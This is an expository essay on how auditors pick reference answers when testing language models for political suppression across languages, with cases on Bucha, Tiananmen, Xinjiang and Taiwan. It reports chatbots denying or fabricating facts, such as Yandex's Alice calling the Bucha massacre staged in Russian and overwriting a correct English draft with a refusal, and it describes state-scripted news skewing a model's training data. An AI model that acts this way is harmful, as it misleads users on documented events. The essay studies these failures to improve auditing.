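# Choosing reference answers when auditing language models for political suppression across languages

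## What a cross-language audit measures and why it needs a reference answer

A cross-language audit puts the same question to a language model in two or more languages and compares the answers. Researchers and policy groups use such audits to look for political suppression, where a model has information on a topic but withholds or distorts it because the topic is politically sensitive. The difference between the model's answers in two languages is called the cross-language gap. To call one of those answers suppressed, the auditor also needs a reference answer, which the auditor treats as unsuppressed and compares with the model's answer.

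### One question in two languages

In January 2026, Policy Genome, a research project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, published an audit of six chatbots on Russia's war against Ukraine. One of its seven questions was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha in early 2022. Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI* that Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, told Russian-speaking users that the massacre was staged. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that in English, Alice first produced a correct answer and then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond.

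An auditor who sees only the two final texts, a falsehood in Russian and a refusal in English, can tell that they differ but not which language is suppressed. If the auditor counts refusals, English looks suppressed, since *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 86% in English and 0% in Russian. If the auditor counts departures from the documented record, Russian looks worse, because 86% of the Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's account. (With seven questions, 86% is six answers, so one changed answer would move either figure by 14 points.) Assuming that the English answer is uncensored wouldn't help, because a refusal gives the auditor nothing to compare the Russian answer with. Samokhodskyi's screen recording of the overwritten draft rules out ignorance as the reason for the English refusal, but most audits have no such recording.

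A Russian official had already complained about the same refusals. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, objected that Alice and a rival assistant would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?". He compared them with ChatGPT, which he had expected to produce propaganda but which gave him one side's opinion and then the other's. Samokhodskyi criticizes two-sided answers as "bothsidesism", at least on the question of who provoked the war. Both critics therefore think Alice should have answered, but they disagree about what a good answer looks like.

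### Refusal, omission and fabrication

Suppression can take several forms. Pan and Xu give an example of each in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study of Chinese and Western models.

- A refusal is an answer that declines to address the question. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, would reply that as an AI assistant it could "only provide objective information".
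- An omission leaves out an element that the reference answer contains. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign sites, and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.
- A fabrication puts false information in the place of true information. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

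Refusals are the easiest form of suppression to count, but an audit that counts only refusals can miss most of the problem. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One produced party propaganda, one gave factual answers, one fabricated and one deflected. He also found that, within a single model family, refusals fell from 25% to 0% over three generations while the answers' slant towards the Chinese Communist Party rose to its maximum. The slant score came from a single judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers), and Frank advises reading it as a rough ranking. The form of non-compliance can also depend on the language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that when Chinese models don't comply in English, they mostly refuse openly, but in Chinese much of their non-compliance takes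 other forms, so a count of refusals understates it there.

### Censorship with and without intent

Pan and Xu define censorship narrowly, as content restrictions that a government mandates and that companies carry out under legal compulsion. An auditor who adopts this definition and finds a fact missing from an answer also has to show that a mandate exists, and give some reason to think that the mandate, rather than a gap in the model's knowledge or a commercial choice, produced the answer. The answers alone cannot show this. Pan and Xu found far more refusals in Chinese models than in Western ones. They argue by eliminating other explanations, and they caution that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the difference.

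Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use the word more loosely. They do not require the restriction to be deliberate because, they note, an outside researcher often cannot assess intent. This lets an auditor apply one test to American, Chinese and Russian models, and count a safety filter at Google on the same terms as a state mandate. But the count then includes harmless answers. Their judge model marked as refusals a Gemini answer that distinguished two famous men called Michael Collins and a Mistral answer to a question that misspelt Clara Petacci's name.

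The two studies also treat fabrication differently. Pan and Xu count a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship, though they concede that it can come from either filtering or hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods about things it knows little about. Noels and colleagues exclude such answers because they think a developer is unlikely to steer a model towards hallucination deliberately. Pan and Xu would therefore count the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist as evidence of censorship, while Noels and colleagues would discard it. This choice matters because hallucinations made up 8.8% of the answers in Noels and colleagues' data, compared with 3.3% for refusals.

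### Ignorance, error and honest disagreement

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the information, and that refusal will look like any other. A correct answer in a second language makes this explanation less likely but doesn't always rule it out, since models can recall the same fact better in one language than in another. Control topics, which are questions where no suppression is expected, show how often a model fails without suppression.

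Ordinary error is harder to separate from suppression, because errors can follow political lines even when nothing has been withheld. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish ones. The estimates were 27% lower (give or take 11 points) in the attacker's language, and the model was also more likely in that language to deny that a strike had happened, as Swissinfo reported. The model is old, but auditors of newer models face the same difficulty. The gap could come from undercounting in Hebrew and Turkish, overcounting in Arabic and Kurdish, or both, and an auditor would need an independent count of the dead to know which. Even with that count, the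 auditor would have shown only error, and would still need a reason to call it suppression.

Some questions may have no single correct answer for a model to withhold. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. On the Aegean islands dispute, for example, the researchers asked in Turkish and in Greek which side was justified. When the parties to a dispute spoke different languages, the models tended to back the side whose language the researchers used. Alali and colleagues point out that nobody can straightforwardly fact-check a normative claim. A Greek answer that favours Greece and a Turkish answer that favours Turkey may each reflect what people write in that language.

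There is some evidence that answers follow opinion in this way. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) matched three models' answers about the war in Ukraine in each language to the countries where it is spoken. Countries whose languages drew more pro-Russian answers also tended to view Russia more favourably in Pew surveys (a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to give Ukraine less aid (about −0.70). This supports honest disagreement as one cause of cross-language gaps, but suppression could still have contributed indirectly, since state media may have shaped the public opinion that the answers resemble.

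### Where the difference arises

A gap between two languages can come from the text a model is trained on, the further training its developer gives it, or the software the developer places around the finished product.

Censorship can shape training text before any developer uses it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and the share reached almost 24% among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese text, on additional documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers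 in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how closely this experiment resembles the training of commercial models. The experiment does show one way a Western model could give a state-friendly answer without any instruction from its developer. Whether this counts as suppression depends partly on the definition. If censors removed a fact from the Chinese web and the model never learned it, then under the definition used here the suppression took place in the press, not in the model.

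Developers then train the model further on how to respond, and they can teach it to avoid or recast certain subjects. The clearest evidence comes from models that users run on their own computers, without a company filter. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, still refused some questions about China when run locally, or gave a stock positive reply. In these cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering. Stock wording and missing reasoning look more like results of deliberate training than of ordinary web text, although running a model locally cannot by itself show which caused them.

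Filters act on the question or the answer from outside the model, and Alice's overwritten reply is what one would expect from a filter. Noels and colleagues look for two signs of a filter: an error message in place of an answer, and an identical refusal to clearly different questions. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, and they warn that users of the consumer products may face other restrictions. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, some prompts ended the conversation and erased it from the history.

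Western products can also withhold information depending on the language of the question. A three-language audit summarised by the Social Science Research Council found that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, even where Google Search gave access to the information.

### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are the clearest legal mandate for suppression. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central regulators issued them on 10 July 2023 (Library of Congress, 2023, *China*), and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that does not reach that public.

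Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation archived by AGORA, requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, alongside terrorism, obscenity and false information. Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to official statistics cited by Pan and Xu, 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

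Other articles cover all three points at which answers can diverge. Article 7 regulates training data, and Article 14 requires providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model through further training. The Measures therefore show an auditor why providers might suppress answers and how they might do it. They do not provide a reference answer, because they prohibit broad categories of content without naming any event, person or fact. They also set no separate rule for answers in English, so an auditor cannot predict from the text how large a cross-language gap should be.

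### The general form of a finding

Every finding of suppression is a claim about how far an answer is from a reference answer. Let *a*(L) be a model's answer in language L, *r* the reference answer, and *d* the auditor's measure of distance, such as the number of missing elements or a judge model's rating. The gap between the English and Russian answers is *d*(*a*(English), *a*(Russian)). This gap doesn't involve *r* and stays the same if the two languages are swapped, so it cannot show which answer is at fault. To claim that the Russian answer is the suppressed one, an auditor needs something like *d*(*a*(Russian), *r*) > *d*(*a*(English), *r*), and a reason to think that political sensitivity caused the difference. Choosing a different *r* can reverse the inequality.

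Measured omissions depend especially directly on the reference answer. If R is the set of elements in the reference and A the set in the model's answer, the omissions are the elements of R that are not in A, so an answer that is complete against one reference can be incomplete against a fuller one. Noels and colleagues say they have no independent ground truth for what a model should mention, and they define R as the elements that at least 80% of their models mention.

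Alice's two answers about Bucha come out differently under four possible references:

| Reference answer | English answer (refusal) | Russian answer ("staged") |
|---|---|---|
| The documented record | Withholds the facts | Contradicts the facts |
| Alice's overwritten English draft | Withholds the draft's content | Contradicts the draft |
| Alice's final English answer | Is itself the reference | Cannot be compared, as the reference is empty |
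| The Kremlin's account | Withholds that account | Agrees with it |

An auditor who adopted the Kremlin's account would accept the Russian answer as correct. That account is false, but the evidence against it comes from investigations of the killings, not from the audit. Samokhodskyi asks for a "shared epistemic baseline" for this reason, and he takes his from court rulings, United Nations investigations and independent journalism.

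Auditors can take *r* from several sources. Western models, used singly or as a panel, are easy to question in bulk, and Chinese and Russian regulators don't directly control them. Using the same model's answer in English keeps the model the same and changes only the language. A model's reasoning can include content that its final answer omits, as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found with DeepSeek-R1, and rewording the question can sometimes bring out the same content. Historical scholarship has sources that readers can check without consulting any model. Auditors can also use a consensus among experts from different countries.

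## The ways in which a political fact can be contested

Before choosing where to get a reference answer, an auditor has to decide what form it should take. A single statement can answer whether Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha. On other political questions, the evidence supports only a range of figures or is compatible with several positions. People call all of these questions "contested", but an auditor who treats them alike may accept a state's denial of a well-documented event as a legitimate point of view, or mark a model down for not taking sides in an unsettled dispute.

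### Five kinds of contested fact

Some events are contested only because a state denies or hides them, as Russia does with the killings in Bucha. These events have a single reference answer, which can mention the denial as a fact about the state but not as a rival account of what happened.

Historians agree that some events happened but know their scale only roughly, as with the death tolls at Nanjing in 1937 and Tiananmen in 1989. The reference for such a question should be a range. If the evidence supports any figure from *l* to *u*, the distance of a model's figure *a* from the reference is max(*l* − *a*, *a* − *u*, 0), which is zero anywhere inside the range. Suppose the evidence on an airstrike supports 100 to 300 deaths, and a model gives 120 in one language and 280 in another. The answers differ by 160, but neither is wrong. If the model repeatedly gave figures near the bottom of the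 range in the attacker's language, every answer would pass, and the auditor would see the slant only by comparing answers about many strikes.

People can also dispute the legal label for an event. In international law, "genocide" requires an intent to destroy a protected group in whole or in part, so two people can agree on every act and still disagree about the label because they infer different intentions. Part of the dispute over China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is of this kind. In such cases, the reference should give one answer about the acts, as far as the evidence settles them, and state who holds which view about the label. But some labels are as well established as the events, so a reference should not present the Holocaust's status as a genocide as one opinion among several.

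Sovereignty claims mix facts about who controls a territory and what documents say with claims about who has the right to rule it. Evaluative terms such as "autocracy" both describe and condemn a government, so people who agree on how it works may still disagree about whether to use the word.

| Kind of contested fact | Example | Form of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-evidenced event that a state denies or hides | Killings in Bucha | One answer |
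| Quantity known only roughly | Death toll at Tiananmen | A range |
| Legal or classificatory label | "Genocide" in Xinjiang | One answer on the acts, attributed positions on the label unless the evidence settles it |
| Sovereignty claim | Status of Taiwan | One answer on control and documents, attributed positions on the right to rule |
| Evaluative description | "Autocracy" | Attributed positions, each with the standard it uses |

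When the reference is a set of attributed positions, a model's answer can fail by omitting a position or by stating one as established fact. An auditor who counts only omissions will miss the second failure.

### Disagreement and evidence

To use the table, an auditor must be able to tell a denied event from an open question. Philosophers of education have argued about how to make this distinction since at least the 1970s, because teachers face a similar choice. A teacher can try to persuade pupils of an answer, which these philosophers call directive teaching, or explain the arguments and let the pupils decide.

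The simplest rule is the behavioural criterion, under which an issue is controversial whenever a number of people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, traces it to a 1971 article by Charles Bailey. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to examine the evidence, but it counts far too many issues as controversial. In 2014, a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda. Bertucio points out that Bailey's rule would permit this assignment, since Holocaust deniers exist.

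In 1981 Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, criticised the behavioural criterion, under which an issue is controversial if people disagree about it. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) describes his two objections. First, people often dispute matters that have a known answer, as when children argue about a capital city or the spelling of a word. Second, if any counter-assertion can create a controversy, even one that merely expresses a vested interest, then "even the shape of the Earth becomes at once controversial". Dearden proposed an epistemic criterion: an issue is controversial when "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to reason".

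Michael Hand defended this criterion in a 2008 article, *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, but he didn't accept all of Dearden's reasoning. He replied that children who argue about a capital city do have a controversy in the ordinary sense, and that what matters is whether a teacher should leave it open. He argued that education aims at rational thought and action, and that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives pupils the impression that beliefs need the support of consensus rather than evidence. Hand also pointed out that the behavioural criterion can exclude questions with several defensible answers, because some are too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about them.

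Under the behavioural criterion, a state can make any fact contested by denying it, which is awkward for an auditor. A denial takes almost no effort, and once a state has made one, the auditor's reference answer has to include it. Alice's Russian answer that the Bucha massacre was staged would then count as one side of a controversy, and its only fault would be omitting the other side. The Russian official Valery Fadeyev, who preferred ChatGPT's two-sided answers, was in effect asking for references of this kind. Samokhodskyi's complaint about "bothsidesism" relies on the epistemic criterion.

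Private groups use the same tactic. Scott writes in *What's Wrong with the "Teach the Controversy" Slogan?* that North American creationists who ask schools to "teach the controversy" over evolution want pupils to think the science is weak, although the request sounds like a call for critical thinking. A government, unlike a lobby group, can also prevent disagreement. If a state silences everyone who doubts its account of an event, the behavioural criterion will make the matter look settled in that country. An auditor who applied the criterion separately in each language could end up with a reference answer that gives both sides in English and one that gives only the official account in the censoring state's language.

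Hand also rejects a political criterion, which says teachers should leave a moral question open only if the public values of a liberal democratic state do not settle it. He objects that teaching whatever morality a society currently favours is hardly respectable philosophy. The objection applies to audits too, since a regulator in Beijing could apply the same reasoning to the "Core Socialist Values" of the Interim Measures and choose very different reference answers.

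These arguments concern classrooms, and not all of them apply to language models. A chatbot has no duty to develop its users' powers of reasoning, so Hand's main argument is of limited use to an auditor. Critics in Hand's own field also dispute it. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) agrees with two earlier critics, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, that pupils need not draw Hand's conclusion from a teacher's silence, because they may think the teacher wants them to work out the answer. Tillson keeps the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where people come to harm if they are misinformed or never told, as with the link between smoking and cancer. This version applies more easily to language models, because someone deciding whether to flee a war or trust a government can also come to harm if a chatbot leaves out what has happened.

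### Who judges the evidence

The most serious objection to the epistemic criterion is that somebody has to decide which views are contrary to reason. The philosopher David Archard argued that sincere and careful people may disagree endlessly about whether a reason is a good one. Hand replied that careful reasoners are not normally confused and have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including about moral reasons. Bertucio finds this hard to believe, given the public arguments over abortion, euthanasia and torture.

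The criterion's own supporters provide some evidence for Archard. In 2007, Hand applied it to whether homosexual acts are wrong. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that Hand examined three arguments that they are, found none rationally defensible, and concluded that teachers should treat the question as settled. Anders and Shudak apply the criterion to same-sex marriage and find the issue controversial, because people reach contrary positions on it by reasoning. The two questions are not identical, but they are close enough to suggest that the verdict depends a good deal on who applies the criterion.

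Bertucio argues that the epistemic criterion reduces to the behavioural one. Dearden defined "reason" as the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of verification that exist at a given time. But a society's standards can be poor, and where people share no standards, the majority or the loudest group will decide what counts as reasonable. Censorship makes this worse, because a state that controls the archives and the press also controls much of the public knowledge its citizens would use to test a claim. An auditor who relies on Dearden's definition therefore has to say whose public knowledge counts.

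Dearden admitted that serious people may disagree about whether a matter is controversial, with one side regarding it as known and the other as open, and he asked whether a vote or a panel of experts could settle such cases. For Anders and Shudak, an issue is controversial if it matters in pupils' lives and the authorities in the relevant field dispute it. Tillson also leans towards requiring expert consensus before a teacher presents something as true, because most teachers know their subjects only at second hand. The same is true of most auditors. But waiting for consensus means treating some known facts as open. Tillson accepts that Darwin's theory of evolution was already knowledge when it still divided Darwin's contemporaries. Somebody also has to choose the experts. Anders and Shudak concede that an unbiased choice may be impossible, and suggest checking whether an expert brings in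 assumptions only to reach a desired conclusion.

Hand's *Revisited* (2025) returns to the 2008 article and the objections to it, and he still defends the criterion. For audits, the force of the objections depends on the kind of question. Dearden divided controversies into four types, which he thought became harder to resolve in this order:

- There is too little evidence to settle the matter.
- People agree on which considerations are relevant but weigh them differently.
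- They disagree about which considerations are relevant.
- They start from different worldviews.

An uncertain death toll is usually a controversy of the first type. A dispute over "genocide" or "autocracy" can involve any of the other three. The Bucha killings do not belong on the list, because the evidence is sufficient. Bertucio accepts that the epistemic criterion has comparatively few problems with empirical questions, and most of his examples of failure are moral ones. So an auditor has fairly good grounds for using the criterion on events and quantities. The auditor should expect reasonable people to dispute the choice of reference for labels, sovereignty and evaluative terms, and should publish the reasons for that choice.

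### Essentially contested concepts

More evidence would not end disagreement over how to use some words. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" are concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He thought that people who argue over them can have respectable arguments and evidence, so they need not be confused or insincere.

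Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The game has no points or referees, and the champions are whoever plays it best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. They are arguing about the same title, but there is no general principle for deciding which side is right.

Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit someone with a valued achievement, and the achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently in importance. What counts as the achievement must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side must know that others use the word differently, and must defend its own use against theirs. These five conditions would also fit some cases of confusion, where people use one word for two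 things. Gallie therefore added that all sides must accept the authority of a shared original example, and that their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the example achieved.

Democracy was one of Gallie's main cases. It can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political leadership, or that citizens take a continuous, active part in political life. Gallie thought Western writers were confused when they treated the power to remove governments as an absolute requirement. He also mentioned governments that insist they are democratic while denying their citizens Western-style free elections.

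"Autocracy" does not meet Gallie's first condition, because people use the term to condemn a state rather than to credit it with an achievement. But people usually call a state an autocracy because they think it fails as a democracy, so much of the dispute over what counts as a democracy also applies to autocracy. When Waight and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether China is an autocracy, differences between the model versions' answers could therefore reflect different standards as well as different claims about the facts.

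Some uses of the word are still open to criticism. Gallie explicitly set aside the question of whether a particular state's practice lives up to the name, and that question is often factual. Once the standard is fixed, there may be one correct answer. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of power, for example, and a model that withholds this has omitted a fact, however it handles the label. A government that prefers the standard of participation still has to show that its citizens take part. A good reference on "autocracy" would name each standard and who uses it, and then describe how far China's institutions meet each one.

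### The status of Taiwan

"Is Taiwan part of China?" looks like one question, but it contains at least four, and they need different references.

**Who governs Taiwan?** The one correct answer is that an administration in Taipei does and Beijing does not. Even Beijing's official account is compatible with this. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) says that the Kuomintang, which lost the civil war, retreated to Taiwan in 1949 and kept using the name "Republic of China". The ministry also acknowledges there that the two sides "are yet to be fully reunified". The dispute is over what to call the administration. ISDP (2025), a Swedish research institute, refers to the governments of the People's Republic and the Republic of China. The ministry writes "so-called" before the second name and denies that it has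 any right to represent a state. An auditor should judge the fact of control separately from the vocabulary, and not mark "Taiwan authorities" as a factual error.

The question of who recognises whom also has one correct answer, as long as the auditor gives a date, since states sometimes switch sides. The ministry counted 183 countries with diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 2025. It went beyond the count by adding that they established relations on the basis of the one-China principle, which includes the claim that Taiwan is part of China. The United States, Canada, Britain and Australia all have relations with Beijing, but Wikiwand's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists them among the governments that dispute Beijing's reading of the resolution. Diplomatic relations therefore do not show what a state thinks about Taiwan's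 status.

**What does Resolution 2758 say?** This question also has one correct answer, because anyone can check it against the text. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 25 October 1971, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions. The preamble to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* recognises the representatives of the People's Republic as the only lawful representatives of China to the United Nations. The Assembly then decided to restore the People's Republic's rights and to expel "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the Kuomintang leader. The word "Taiwan" does not appear, as The Strategist's *UN Resolution 2758 was never about Taiwan. Beijing just pretends it was* emphasises. The ministry doesn't claim otherwise, but argues that the resolution could not have used the name "Republic of China" or referred to "the Taiwan authorities", because that government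 had lost any right to represent China.

The parties disagree about what follows from the resolution, so the reference answer has to attribute their positions. Beijing argues that China helped to found the United Nations in 1945 as the Republic of China, and that in 1949 a new government replaced the old one within the same state, whose territory stayed the same. In its view, the United Nations accepts representatives only from sovereign states, and Taiwan, as part of China, isn't one, so the Assembly's decision about who represents China also settled who represents Taiwan. Beijing also cites legal opinions from the UN Secretariat that describe Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status".

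Critics reply that the Assembly decided much less. Drun and Glaser (2022) argue from the minutes and the rival draft resolutions that states meant only to transfer the seat. They also quote Zhou Enlai, China's premier, as saying that if the resolution passed, Taiwan's status would be "not yet decided". The legal scholar Jacques deLisle holds that the Assembly did not decide whether Taiwan is a state or part of the People's Republic, and had no power to do so. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* attributes the UN bodies' acceptance of Beijing's reading partly to Chinese pressure and partly to misunderstanding. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published the stronger claim that Taiwan became a state through the constitutional changes and democratisation that began in the 1990s. This claim does not follow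 from deLisle's view of the resolution.

Both sides say the matter is closed. Drun and Glaser call Beijing's reading a fallacy, and the ministry calls the claim that Taiwan's status is undetermined a "pernicious falsehood". Dearden worried about this situation, in which the parties disagree about whether there is a controversy. An auditor can still narrow the dispute. The resolution looks like weak evidence that Taiwan belongs to China, because its text doesn't address the point and Beijing assumes it as a premise. The ministry also points to the failure of an American proposal to seat both governments, but by its own account the Assembly never voted on that proposal. Whether Taiwan is part of China on other grounds is a wider question. Beijing says Japan's defeat in 1945 settled it, and supporters of Taiwanese statehood point to the 1990s. Here the auditor needs a reference answer that attributes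 each position to those who hold it.

Suppose an auditor asks a model about Resolution 2758 in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the model says the resolution states that Taiwan belongs to China. In English, it says the resolution doesn't mention Taiwan and that no UN body has ever taken a view on Taiwan's status. The Chinese answer presents Beijing's inference as the resolution's wording. The English answer is right about the wording but wrong about UN bodies, because the Secretariat has taken a view in its legal opinions. If the auditor expected suppression only in Chinese, they could easily miss the error in the English answer.

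## Western models, singly or as a panel, as the reference

The easiest way to get a reference answer is to ask another developer's model. An auditor who suspects a Chinese model of suppression can put the same questions to an American model, in the same language and on the same day. The auditor can then look for elements of the American model's answers that the Chinese model's answers lack, or use the American model's refusal rate as the rate to expect without censorship.

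Either way, getting from "these models differ" to "this one suppresses" takes three premises:

- The comparison model is free of the mandate that the auditor suspects of shaping the audited model.
- Both models know the same facts.
- The comparison model has no suppression or slant of its own.

An equation shows what happens when a premise fails. Suppose a model's refusal rate *p* has three parts: refusals that a state mandate causes (*m*), refusals that come from the developer's own caution about politics (*c*), and refusals that come from ignorance (*k*). For an audited model A and a comparison model B,

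*p*(A) − *p*(B) = [*m*(A) + *c*(A)] − [*m*(B) + *c*(B)] + [*k*(A) − *k*(B)].

The auditor wants to measure *m*(A) + *c*(A), the audited model's political refusals. The difference in refusal rates equals that sum only if B has no political refusals and the two models are equally ignorant. The equation is approximate because a real refusal can have several causes at once, but it shows the direction of the errors. Suppression looks smaller than it is when the comparison model is cautious, and larger when the audited model knows less than the comparison model.

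### Refusals in Chinese and American models

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law. They questioned most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

Pan and Xu's supporting information lists a source for every question: 74 came from pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015, 57 from Human Rights Watch's China reports for 2015 to 2022, and 14 from events that the government had censored on social media. The 88 questions from blocked pages and censored events reflect what the censors considered sensitive, so they depend relatively little on the researchers' own politics. Human Rights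 Watch's reports reflect what a critic of the government considered important, which may be different.

Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations per model, in random order (Ernie Bot's limits meant fewer). They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule matched human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

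| Model | Origin | Refusals | Completely inaccurate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8.3% | 172 |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% | about 22% | about 270 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | about 18% | about 180 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 8.6% | 422 |
| Llama 2 "uncensored" | US | 2.8% | not scored | 319 |
| GPT-4 | US | about 2% | 10–11% | about 380 |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | not scored | 315 |
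| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6–7% | about 515 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | about 8% | about 980 |

The choice of American model hardly affects the comparison of refusal rates. BaiChuan's rate is 57 to 60 percentage points higher than the American models' rates, and even ChatGLM's is more than three times the highest American rate. The "uncensored" version of Llama 2 refused slightly more often than the ordinary version. The difference is well within statistical noise, but it suggests that a refusal rate of 1% or 2% does not necessarily reflect censorship.

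The choice of reference model matters much more for response length, which Pan and Xu also use as a sign of censorship. All four Chinese models give shorter answers than GPT-4o, but ChatGLM gives longer answers than GPT-4. The two OpenAI models differ by about 600 characters, several times the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek, so an auditor who relied on length could reach very different conclusions by changing the comparison model.

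### The reference behind the accuracy score

Pan and Xu measured accuracy against a set of benchmark answers in Chinese, not against the American models' answers. They called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it failed to convey the key components. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. An answer about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has to identify it as a novel and name its author. The scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time.

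Pan and Xu do not name whoever wrote the benchmark answers, either in the article or in its supporting information. According to the supporting information, they compiled the questions themselves in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. The omission makes no difference for a question about who wrote a novel, but for questions about the 2008 unrest in Tibet or Taiwan's independence movement, somebody had to decide which components of the answer were key, and readers cannot find out who.

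The accuracy results are also weaker than the refusal results. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did clearly worse than every GPT model. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did slightly better than GPT-4 and slightly worse than GPT-3.5, and their differences from GPT-3.5 are not statistically significant. An auditor with only the accuracy scores would have little reason to suspect BaiChuan, the model that refused most.

BaiChuan's score may look good partly because it answered so few questions. Its 8.3% rate of completely inaccurate answers cannot include refusals, which made up 60% of its responses. If Pan and Xu divided the inaccurate answers by all responses, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan attempted were completely inaccurate (8.3 out of 39.8), as were about 35% of DeepSeek's. If they left refusals out of the total, the published figures are already the rates for attempted answers. Either way, a model that refuses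 the hardest questions has fewer chances to get them wrong, so an auditor should report the refusal and inaccuracy rates together.

In some of the inaccurate answers, the model disputes the question's premise. Asked about "the pro-democracy activist Wei Jingsheng", one Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed him to be one, and added that everyone should obey the law. Pan and Xu call this refutation. The question had supplied the description that the model rejected, and they acknowledge that a model might respond differently to Ai Weiwei "the artist" than to Ai Weiwei "the pro-democracy activist".

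### Whether both models know the same facts

When a Chinese model refuses a question that an American model answers, the reason may be that the Chinese model never learned the answer. Pan and Xu accept that decades of censorship have removed much of the material on protests from the Chinese web, and therefore from the text that Chinese developers use for training. Their list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so they probably count some honest admissions of ignorance as refusals.

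Noels and colleagues had the same difficulty in their audit of models from several countries. Some of the answers that their judge model marked as refusals only stated that the audited model did not know the person. Noels and colleagues accept that these answers could be harmless, but add that a model could have made something up instead, so one that gives this answer mainly about certain politicians may be showing a kind of caution. The answer alone cannot rule out either reading.

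Pan and Xu mainly use 30 less-sensitive questions as controls for ignorance and other non-political causes. If Chinese models refused more because of weaker technology, different customers or a more reticent style, they should also refuse more on these questions. They did, but by a much smaller margin. Their answers to these questions were also about as long as those of the American models, except GPT-4o.

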